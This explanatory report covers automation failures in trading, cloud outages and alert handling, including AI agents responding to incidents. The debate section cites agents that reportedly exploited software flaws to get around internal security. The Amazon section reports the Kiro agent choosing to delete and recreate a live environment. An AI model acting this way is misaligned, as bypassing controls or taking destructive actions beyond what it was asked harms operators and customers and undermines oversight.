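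From 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these warnings as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the day's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million every second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

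Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers while the system was still trading. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The engineers had a plausible theory that the latest change was to blame, and they acted on it everywhere at once. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

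The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation, or someone acting on the emails, could have prevented the loss. This is easier to see in hindsight, but an earlier incident had pointed to the same weakness. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send faulty orders. Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings.

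Most of Knight's trades stood. Regulators had set clearer thresholds for cancelling trades after 2010, and exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Some of Knight's counterparties had received better prices than they otherwise would have, and cancelling everything would have moved Knight's loss onto others.

### Limits on orders and limits on prices

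The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's loss. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach an exchange. So Knight failed to apply a control that already existed. It had reviewed its systems when the rule came in, but it mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

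Other controls apply to prices. The SEC approved price bands in 2012, and exchanges began introducing them in 2013. Shares in large companies must normally trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC also banned one-cent placeholder bids like those that did so much damage in 2010.

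Price bands and exposure limits detect different faults. Price bands would have stopped shares from trading at one cent in 2010, but they would have missed much of Knight's trading, because Knight contributed to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks it traded by mistake. A limit on the firm's total exposure would have covered all 154.

Price bands can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were paused, so some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

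### China's circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. China introduced one for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and for the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, triggering a 15-minute halt. Its loss reached 7% within about seven minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the first halt came less than 15 minutes after the market opened, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. It said the circuit breaker had drawn prices towards the threshold, which researchers call the magnet effect, but had not been the main cause of the fall.

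In theory, the magnet effect arises because investors hurry to sell before a halt. Suppose an investor needs cash by the evening and the index is down 6%. If trading may halt at 7%, waiting for a better price is risky, so the investor sells now. Each such sale pushes the index closer to the threshold and gives the next investor more reason to hurry. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a mathematical model that a halt can increase volatility in this way. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, later used another model to show that prices become more volatile as a halt approaches and more likely to reach it.

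Chinese investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Even without the circuit breaker, the index closed down 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January. Both closing losses were smaller than 7%, which is consistent with a magnet effect, but two days are weak evidence.

Results from other markets are mixed. In Taiwan, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices rose faster as they neared the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster as they neared the lower one. In Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect. American markets halted for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall, and none of those falls reached the next threshold of 13%. An industry working group concluded that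 the halts had calmed trading without causing harm.

The designs may explain much of the difference. In China, the threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause, so investors who returned after the pause had a strong reason to sell first. The American thresholds are six points apart, and the first one stops trading for 15 minutes. The Chicago pause in 2010 lasted five seconds, so investors had little reason to rush to sell before it.

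### Warnings about AI traders

Evidence on whether AI agents could cause similar crashes comes mainly from surveys, expert judgement and simulations. In *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. But Breeden warned that if many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could amplify price swings when markets are under stress. Breeden also raised the idea of a market-wide "kill switch" for faulty AI models, and said that keeping a person involved in every action was unlikely to be realistic.

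Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has sounded more concerned about AI over time. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that he told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was a possible risk. By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

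That month the committee still judged the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 46% of responding firms had deployed agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had deployed ones with broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not show how many agents trade.

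### Simulations of AI agents selling together

Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. The baseline gives the agents 5% of the market and uses price histories of 20 large American companies. Each agent checks its client's portfolio every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves. The agents trade immediately, and their trades move prices according to a square-root rule, so selling four times as much pushes the price down twice as far.

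Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. Kohli also simulated a conventional automated adviser with the same views that reviewed each client once every 21 trading days. The AI arrangement produced falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. That supports the idea that faster reactions do harm, but the estimate is rough, because at a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79. The conventional adviser also staggered its reviews across clients and did not respond to surges of client interest, so speed was not the only difference.

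Using more AI companies did not help. In September 2026 one company accounted for about 80% of chatbot use worldwide, and it seems natural to blame a market-wide sale on so many agents sharing one model. But in the simulation, the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The market fell as a whole when their risk rules reacted to the same rise in volatility, whichever company's model they used. Kohli tested several remedies at the 5% share:

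| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI companies | none measurable |
| Strong random variation in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the agents' total trading on busy days | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Giving clients' risk rules different settings | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, varied settings and a moderate cap together | 63% smaller |

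The strictest cap worked best of the three tested, but it restricted trading on 54% of days. When combined with the other two measures, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days because they had already spread out the selling. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients from the combination.

The best remedy also depended on the risk rule. When every agent reacted to volatility, varied settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by 19%. When every agent reacted to losses, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34%, and varied settings had no clear effect. Having several AI companies did help in one situation, when false information reached only the agents that used one company's model. The market then fell 1.05% if that company served 80% of agents and 0.19% if it served 10%.

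Kohli also replayed real crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of nearly 40%. In the 2008 replay, they made the crash slightly shallower because they sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached the bottom.

Kohli's agents follow written rules and are not language models, though Kohli set the similarity of their opinions to match measurements of real language models. The simulated market has no bargain hunters to buy when the agents sell. Trading stops after a 7% fall, but the agents do not anticipate the halt, so the simulation cannot show whether they would rush to sell before it. This limitation matters for a kill switch because a language model that reads the news could learn the switch's threshold.

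Another simulation, in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), did use the decisions of real language models. With 200 agents trading one stock, the price crashed in nine of ten runs, and with 400 it crashed in all five. The crashes happened because many agents sold all their holdings in the same round of decisions. Making them sell in smaller pieces only raised the number of agents needed for a crash. In a market five times as deep, a crash took 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to trade the same stock on the advice of the same model.

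## Outage reports: automated repairs that made failures spread

Cloud computing companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet, have to keep running when their computers malfunction, whereas an exchange can stop trading. They therefore rely on automated remediation, meaning repairs and protective actions that software takes without human approval. On 19 and 20 October 2025, such software helped turn a fault in one database service into an outage of more than 14 hours at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

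AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes three faults in the outage, each of which helped cause the next. AWS did not call any of the failed automation AI, and its account is consistent with programs that follow fixed rules. All times below are Pacific, as in the summary.

### First fault: clean-up software deletes the plan in use

AWS's customers and many of its own services use DynamoDB, a database service. To connect to it, a program first looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for a service like DynamoDB in each region. These records change whenever AWS adds machines or hardware fails, so no team could keep them current by hand.

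A program called the planner checks which machines are healthy and regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three other programs, called enactors, then copy the latest plan into the address book. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one of them fails.

Late on 19 October, they interfered with one another:

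1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, which was true at the time. It then ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It did not repeat the check it had made at the start.
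4. The second enactor began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

At 11:48 p.m. DynamoDB's main address stopped pointing to any machines. Losing the active plan also prevented any enactor from applying a new one, so the automation could not repair the error it had caused. Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the records after two hours and 37 minutes.

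The slow enactor acted on old information, like the program in the delayed-feedback model that kept removing agents it had already removed. The planner's speed also contributed, because it produced so many newer plans during the delay that the clean-up deleted the old one. If the planner had been slower, the old plan might have survived long enough for a later update to replace it. But the clean-up rule was flawed at any speed, because it deleted plans by age without checking whether they were in use.

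### Second fault: leases expire faster than software can renew them

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual computers that run on AWS's physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that the two are in contact, and must check in with the server every few minutes to renew it. If a lease expires, the virtual computers already on that server keep working, but EC2 cannot start new ones there.

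The check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out across the region while it was down. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management program tried to set up all the missing leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out and the program queued new ones, a state AWS called "congestive collapse".

As a hypothetical example of how a queue can get stuck like this, suppose the program can process 100 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 servers need leases. In the first ten minutes, 1,000 servers get them. The other 4,000 attempts expire, and the program adds 4,000 new ones to the end of the queue. If it works through the queue in order without discarding expired attempts, it needs 40 minutes to get past the old ones. By then the new ones have expired too, so the program never sets up another lease. If engineers instead empty the queue and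 admit 1,000 servers at a time, the remaining 4,000 servers get leases in 40 minutes.

AWS's engineers did something similar. They had no procedure for this situation and cautiously tried several measures. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the management program, which cleared those machines' queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. This recovery took about three hours, longer than the database fault that had made it necessary.

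### Third fault: failover removes working machines

A new virtual computer also needs network settings before it can communicate. The lease problem had delayed these settings, and the program that distributes them fell behind when launches resumed, so EC2 was starting computers that had no working connection yet.

This disrupted the health checks in another service, the Network Load Balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over a customer's machines. The health checker regularly tests each machine and removes any that fail from service. It was now testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed the test. Many passed a later check and returned to service, then failed again.

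All this removing and restoring overloaded the health checker and delayed its tests. The delays set off automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire zone (a group of data centres) when the zone appears to have failed. The failover took working machines out of service, and connections failed where a customer's remaining machines could not carry the traffic.

Other automation acted on the same false signals or could not complete its repairs:

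- From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks caused software to shut down machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. EC2 was still struggling to start replacements, so parts of Lambda ran short of capacity.
- Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, normally replaces machines whose login credentials have expired. It began replacements that it could not finish, which made some customers' databases unavailable. AWS restored the last of these at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

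AWS's monitoring detected the load balancer problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched automatic failover off, which brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. Customers had less protection against a real failure while it was off, but that was a reasonable risk because failover had been removing working machines.

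### The promised cap on failover

AWS promised a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover, but it didn't say what the limit would be. Suppose an application runs on 30 machines, ten in each of three zones, and needs 18 to handle its traffic. If the health checker wrongly marks every machine in two zones as unhealthy, failover removes 20 machines, and the remaining ten can answer at most 56% of requests. If failover could remove only ten machines, the remaining 20 could handle all the traffic.

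The cap does some harm when two zones really have failed. It leaves ten broken machines in service, so about half of all requests go to them and fail. Without the cap, the ten working machines could answer at most 56% of requests, so the cap does this application little harm. It would do much more harm to an application that needed only eight machines, because uncapped failover would have kept that application running normally. The right cap therefore depends on how much spare capacity the application has.

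AWS also switched off the DynamoDB planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against wrong plans. For EC2, it promised to test recovery from mass lease failures and to limit incoming work based on queue length.

The October 2025 outage doesn't show that AWS would do better to repair its systems by hand. Shortly afterward, Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, put AWS's availability at 99.84% over one year and 99.95% over five. That is about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five, so the outage may account for most of it. Judging the automation by this outage alone would ignore the failures it prevented, which these figures don't count.

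### Overloads that outlast their cause

The lease fault continued for three hours after engineers had fixed the database. It resembles the metastable failures mentioned earlier, in which a system keeps overloading itself after the trigger is gone. The idea comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021), which draws on years of experience running large computer systems.

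*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how efficient design makes a system vulnerable. A database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database. Most fail, and users' programs send them again. The cache can refill only with answers from the database, so the overload may continue even after the cache is working again.

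Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common such failures are. They studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. Retries of failed requests sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by refusing some requests. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

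These counts cover only failures serious enough for a public report, and many reports left out details, so the researchers sometimes had to use their judgement. AWS has not called the October 2025 lease fault metastable, but it fits the definition and was fixed in the usual way. The failover fault is harder to classify. Engineers switched failover off an hour before the network delays ended, so nobody knows whether the fault would have continued without the delays.

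The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper. His only criticism was that it overstated the novelty of the idea, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. More recently, researchers have tried to predict the failures. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combined queueing models, simulations and small imitations of real services to work out when a service becomes vulnerable.

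Metastable failures are hard to repair automatically because the obvious responses can make them worse. Retrying a failed request or replacing a machine that doesn't answer normally helps, but in an overloaded system both add work. Huang and colleagues also warned that people can aggravate a metastable failure by changing code or settings without understanding the failure.

### Should AI agents respond first?

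In August 2026, two engineers took opposite sides on whether AI agents should make such repairs. Boris Tane argued that agents should be the first to respond when an alarm goes off. At most software companies, engineers take turns being "on call", which can mean getting up at night to investigate. Tane (2026) pointed out in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies set alarms to go off rarely because each one takes up an engineer's attention, so they ignore weak signs of trouble, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times.

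Agents can check many results without taking up engineers' time, so Tane would run thousands of checks and let agents sort the results. The agents would close false alarms with an explanation, investigate the rest and fix what they could, either through existing automation or by proposing a code change for an engineer to approve. They would call a person only for problems they could not solve, and would hand over the evidence they had collected. Tane added that coding agents now change software so quickly that the time people need to find out what broke limits how fast a company can work.

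Tane is building a product for this purpose, but recommends a cautious start. Tane suggests that a team give an agent read-only access, let it investigate the team's noisiest alert for two weeks, and count how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a good test of whether the agent can dismiss false alarms, but a much weaker test of how it handles rare, serious failures, because two weeks of that alert may not include one.

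Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). Hochstein accepted that agents would fix many problems, but worried about the complex incident that an agent cannot handle and tries to fix anyway. Tane expects the agent to recognise its limits and call someone. Hochstein expects that sooner or later an agent will make things worse, and that people will get involved only after several failed repairs. They will then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has changed. They may even have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

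Hochstein argues that a program that can handle many situations has to be complex, and that the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to predict what it will do in a crisis. Hochstein does not expect better models to solve this, because engineers can usually guess how a colleague will act, but agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would. Hochstein's example is an OpenAI talk about agents that exploited unknown software flaws to get around internal security, causing incidents at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face.

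The October 2025 outage supports part of this prediction. Engineers had to stop automated repairs before they could recover, and they didn't manage to stop them until almost three hours after detecting the problem. But the automated repair, failover, did only one thing, and engineers could switch it off. An agent with broad permissions might restart machines, change settings and install new code in the same hour, so people would still have to trace all those changes after stopping it.

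### Evidence from incidents and tests

No incident that clearly matches Hochstein's prediction seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because companies don't have to publish such failures and many still don't let agents make repairs on their own.

The closest known case is an older one at Amazon. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that engineers used Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes in December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This reportedly caused a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its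 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

Both accounts could be true. Amazon did not address what the agent had decided to do, and wrong permissions can explain why it was able to do it. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, among other safeguards. But the engineers had reportedly asked for changes, not for help with an ongoing failure, so the case provides little evidence about using agents to respond to outages.

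A wave of outages hit the United States in November 2026. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, linked some of them to botched patches for security flaws that AI had found, but not to agents repairing live systems. These outages therefore don't settle whether automated repairs made failures spread either.

Controlled tests come closer to Hochstein's scenario. *SREGym* (2026) gives AI agents faults to diagnose and repair in running software, including metastable failures, in which a hidden setting makes the system vulnerable and a separate fault pushes it into overload. The agents reliably found the triggering fault but almost never found the hidden setting, which produced no errors. No agent worked out how the two interacted.

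Some agents fixed the failure anyway by correcting the fault and restarting the affected services, which cleared the excess work. Others were misled by symptoms, including one that blamed a nonexistent network rule, proposed repairs to it and never restarted anything. So an agent can sometimes repair a system it does not understand, but only if it chooses the right standard remedy. Even then, it may leave in place a hidden weakness that could contribute to the next failure.

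*SRE-Marathon* (2026) reports that the best results on *SREGym*, across all its faults, were 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. *SRE-Marathon* is a newer test that runs continuously, with overlapping faults that become more frequent, and agents have to notice problems as well as fix them. The best score on it was 41.3 out of 100. The two tests are scored differently, so the gap between them does not measure how much harder continuous work is. However, overlapping faults are closer to what happened in October 2025, when each recovery exposed another problem.

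In a third test, *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents tried to repair faults in real open-source programs under steady traffic. The best agent passed 64.3% of the time across 20 tasks. The failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and "unsafe regressions", in which a repair damages something else. Hochstein fears this last kind, but in the test no other automation was reacting to the damage at the scale of a cloud company. A failure rate of about a third also doesn't prove that agents are worse than people, who misdiagnose faults too.

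In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described a similar pattern from real incidents. Palcuie found that AI was superhuman at reading logs but still tended to mistake correlation for cause. People also make this mistake, as Knight Capital's engineers did when they blamed their newest code.

### How much companies let agents do

Some companies that have published accounts of their agents leave the final decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the Amazon team behind Kiro. When AI responses to customers began to stall at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis with evidence in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call chose what to do next. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its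 actions only read information. A wrong diagnosis can still mislead the engineer, but it cannot damage the service by itself.

This agent can also spread mistakes through engineers' corrections, which the team stores and supplies to all later sessions. Somarouthu acknowledged that the software once accepted whatever text was waiting to be stored. One bad entry in such a system could influence every later investigation until somebody removed it.

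In *Stories from the Factory Floor*, the software company LaunchDarkly describes three agents that turn an alert into a proposed code change without routine human help. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder for failures in the company's systems for building and testing software. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced this to a setting that someone had turned on that morning. Mistakes in a test system can let faulty code through, but they do not immediately disconnect customers.

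Companies that sell AI repair tools promise much faster repairs. In a post about automated incident repair, AWS reported that early users of its DevOps Agent had cut their average repair time by up to 75%. At an AWS conference in December 2026, the company NeuBird introduced an agent that acts as incident commander, the person who normally directs the response to an outage, and calls in people when it needs their judgement. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) reported a claim by NeuBird's president that the company could build a security patch and help install it within seconds, subject to the customer's approval rules. The same work used to take one large technology company a week.

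These are sales claims, and neither AWS nor NeuBird gave a figure for repairs that made things worse. A faster patch gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw. But if the patch is faulty and the customer's rules let it reach every machine within seconds, no one has time to notice the first failures and stop it. Trying the patch on a few machines for an hour, similar to Google's trial releases, would reduce that risk and still take far less than a week.

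## Field reports: faster detection without more capacity to respond

Many organisations have automated detection but left the response to people. Those people can then face an alert storm, a burst of alerts too large for them to assess.

### Alert storms

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged Texaco's oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms between them, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act. The alarms came from a conventional control system without AI.

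HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes other faults too. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave operators no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to think, but the system would still have wrongly shown the valve as open.

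Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyNet*, describe a much larger alert storm at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. Half of the cables connecting a data centre to the internet failed at once, and monitoring tools sent more than 10,000 alerts within minutes. Staff saw that several devices were losing data and isolated them, as their standard procedure required, but that didn't help. They then suspected that a technician needed to repair damaged cables. They inspected every device before they realised that some cables still worked but were overloaded. They fixed the problem by limiting some services' traffic and moving other services elsewhere, but it took several hours. One monitoring tool had reported the overload at the start, but nobody had noticed it among the other alerts.

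Alibaba's network staff can diagnose a failure quickly when they have no more than about 20 alerts to read. No single tool detects every failure (the best covers 84% and the worst 3%), so Alibaba runs many at once. Together they cover the failures that any one tool would miss, but in a serious failure nearly all of them raise alerts at the same time, and staff receive far more than 20.

Most alerts in a storm are symptoms of the same fault. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes a storm of 2,751 alerts at Huawei Cloud between 7 a.m. and noon one day. Some alerts repeated earlier ones, and others arose as failures spread from service to service. When a storage service fails, for example, a database that relies on it soon raises alerts too.

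Engineers can therefore discard most of a storm if they keep the right alerts. In *Understanding and Handling Alert Storm for Online Service Systems* (2020), Zhao, Chen and colleagues carried out the first empirical study of alert storms and built a program that picks out a small, representative set of alerts. The program used machine learning but no language model, and it cut the number of alerts engineers had to examine by more than 98%. In a storm of 10,000 alerts, a 98% cut would still leave 200, ten times as many as Alibaba's staff can handle comfortably.

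### Filters in live use

Alibaba's own filter, SkyNet, groups alerts by time and place, discards unimportant ones and ranks the groups by their effect on customers' traffic. Its designers chose rules and simple algorithms over a language model because the network produced about 10 million log entries every 15 minutes, more than any model could process. They also worried that a wrong diagnosis would mislead staff.

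Yang and colleagues report that SkyNet cut the average time to contain a severe failure by 80% and missed no failures in a year and a half. Elsewhere they say it shortened the response to more than 80% of failures, which is a different claim. The report of no misses is fairly believable because customers complain when their network stops working, which is how staff often learned of failures before SkyNet.

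Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, describe an AI system for handling alerts at a large internet company they call Company-X. One of the company's gaming platforms produced about 300,000 alerts a day. A machine-learning model now removes 95% of them, which leaves about ten a minute. A language model reads the rest and, only when someone needs to act, writes a summary with a likely cause and a suggested fix. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21.

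The researchers trained the first model to recognize noise by adding an imaginary alert that goes off every minute. The model discards real alerts that behave much like this one. An alert usually goes off that often because someone has set its threshold too low, but a slow fault that nobody has noticed could also keep it going for days.

Yu and colleagues measured the filter's mistakes with an F1 score, which combines the share of critical alerts that the filter keeps with the share of kept alerts that are critical. With a score of 0.92, the filter could have missed anywhere from none to 15% of the critical alerts. The researchers used engineers' incident reports to decide which alerts were critical, so the score ignores any failure that nobody reported.

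They also tested Zhao and colleagues' program on Company-X's data, where it removed 89% to 91% of alerts but discarded some critical ones. They make a competing system, but their result still suggests that a filter can do worse when it moves to another company.

Yu and colleagues found a large fall in recovery time, but they had no comparison group. Companies tend to adopt a filter after an especially bad period, when some improvement would probably follow anyway. Company-X has more than 200 systems, so it could have installed the filter on a random half of them first and compared recovery times.

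Company-X's engineers were more cautious about letting AI change the alert rules. The AI proposed 1,174 changes after checking each one against past alerts to make sure it would not have hidden anything critical, but engineers accepted only 32%. They approved 81% of the proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only about 11% of those that added conditions about timing, such as silencing an alert during a regular nightly restart. Yu and colleagues explain that rules based on timing often go wrong when workloads vary. For example, a rule that silences an alert during a harmless 2 a.m. restart would also hide a real crash at that time.

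### When AI closes security alerts

In a company's security centre, analysts decide whether each alert is harmless or needs investigation. Some companies now let AI close the alerts it judges harmless. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a system called AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions, as an example of AI that greatly reduces workload while missing few attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that AACT ran in a real security centre. But a system that imitates analysts may also learn to close alerts about the kinds of attack they tend to miss. If its developers score it against the analysts' decisions, those misses count as correct answers.

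Researchers can avoid this problem by using recorded or simulated attacks, because they know which alerts are real. Their results are much worse. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from the logs of a four-day attack scenario. The agents could search the logs before closing an alert or passing it to a person. Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 alerts that the attack had caused.

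The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches had returned no records. The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before passing it on, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again. Having an agent review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors.

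Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges the dispute. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, close to the 18% that a flawless system would have passed on. The earlier designs passed on 8.5% to 14%.

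Two detection rules about failed web requests accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the test and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter for those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts, but the agents didn't know that. On a busy public website, the same rules would also flag many innocent errors, so the exact miss rates are a poor guide to other networks. Trusting an empty search would still be dangerous on any network.

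*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulated company. A language model closed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but left 31% to 44% of the attacks it saw with no open alerts. Canale then sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the others only when its confidence was very high.

With those limits, Google's Gemini 4 closed none of the 25 attacks it had to judge in the first three simulations, and closed four attacks in three new ones. The complete system, including the detectors that feed the model, found 61% of attacks in the first three simulations, with about six false alarms a day, and 57% in the new ones. It found only 17% of attacks of kinds that Canale had not used to tune it.

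Canale also made the simulated company ten times larger without giving its analysts more time. The share of attacks the detectors could find while raising at most ten false alarms a day fell by half. Running the detectors cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so computing power was not the obstacle.

AI can also do worse than chance at ranking alerts. In a test from *CT0* (2026), a model ranked about 47,000 groups of alerts, and reviewers had time for roughly the top quarter. That quarter contained only 6% of the groups linked to attacks. Picking groups at random would have found about 25%, and ranking them by how many alerts each contained found 42%. The model had little information to rank by, only the type of alert and a rough count, and a faster or larger model would have had the same limited data.

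None of these security tests took place in a working security centre, and companies rarely publish reports about filters that failed, so differences in method partly explain the contrast with Alibaba and Company-X. There are also reasons to expect filters to handle network failures better than attacks. A broken cable sets off thousands of alerts, and a filter can discard nearly all of them as long as it keeps one good clue. A careful attacker may set off only one or two. Customers also complain when a network failure is missed, while attackers try to keep a missed attack hidden.

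### Reports of child abuse

Automated detection can also overload people outside the organisation that uses it. American law requires online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, which makes the reports available to police. In February 2026, investigators testified in New Mexico's case against Meta that the company's automated moderation was sending them large numbers of tips they could not use. New Mexico officials described many of the tips as "trash", according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026).

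A tip can be useless because the flagged post is legal or because the report contains too little to identify anyone. Even a correct tip can take police longer to act on if nobody at the company has looked at the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that investigators had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had viewed them. The case concerned file matching, not AI, and some other appeals courts have disagreed. Where the ruling applies, investigators may have to apply for a warrant because a company skipped human review to save time.

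In court in March, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, blamed federal reporting law for the excess reports. An online service risks a fine if it knowingly fails to report abuse material, but not if it sends a report that turns out to be worthless. Congress raised the maximum fines in 2024. Takáts predicted something close to this for banks.

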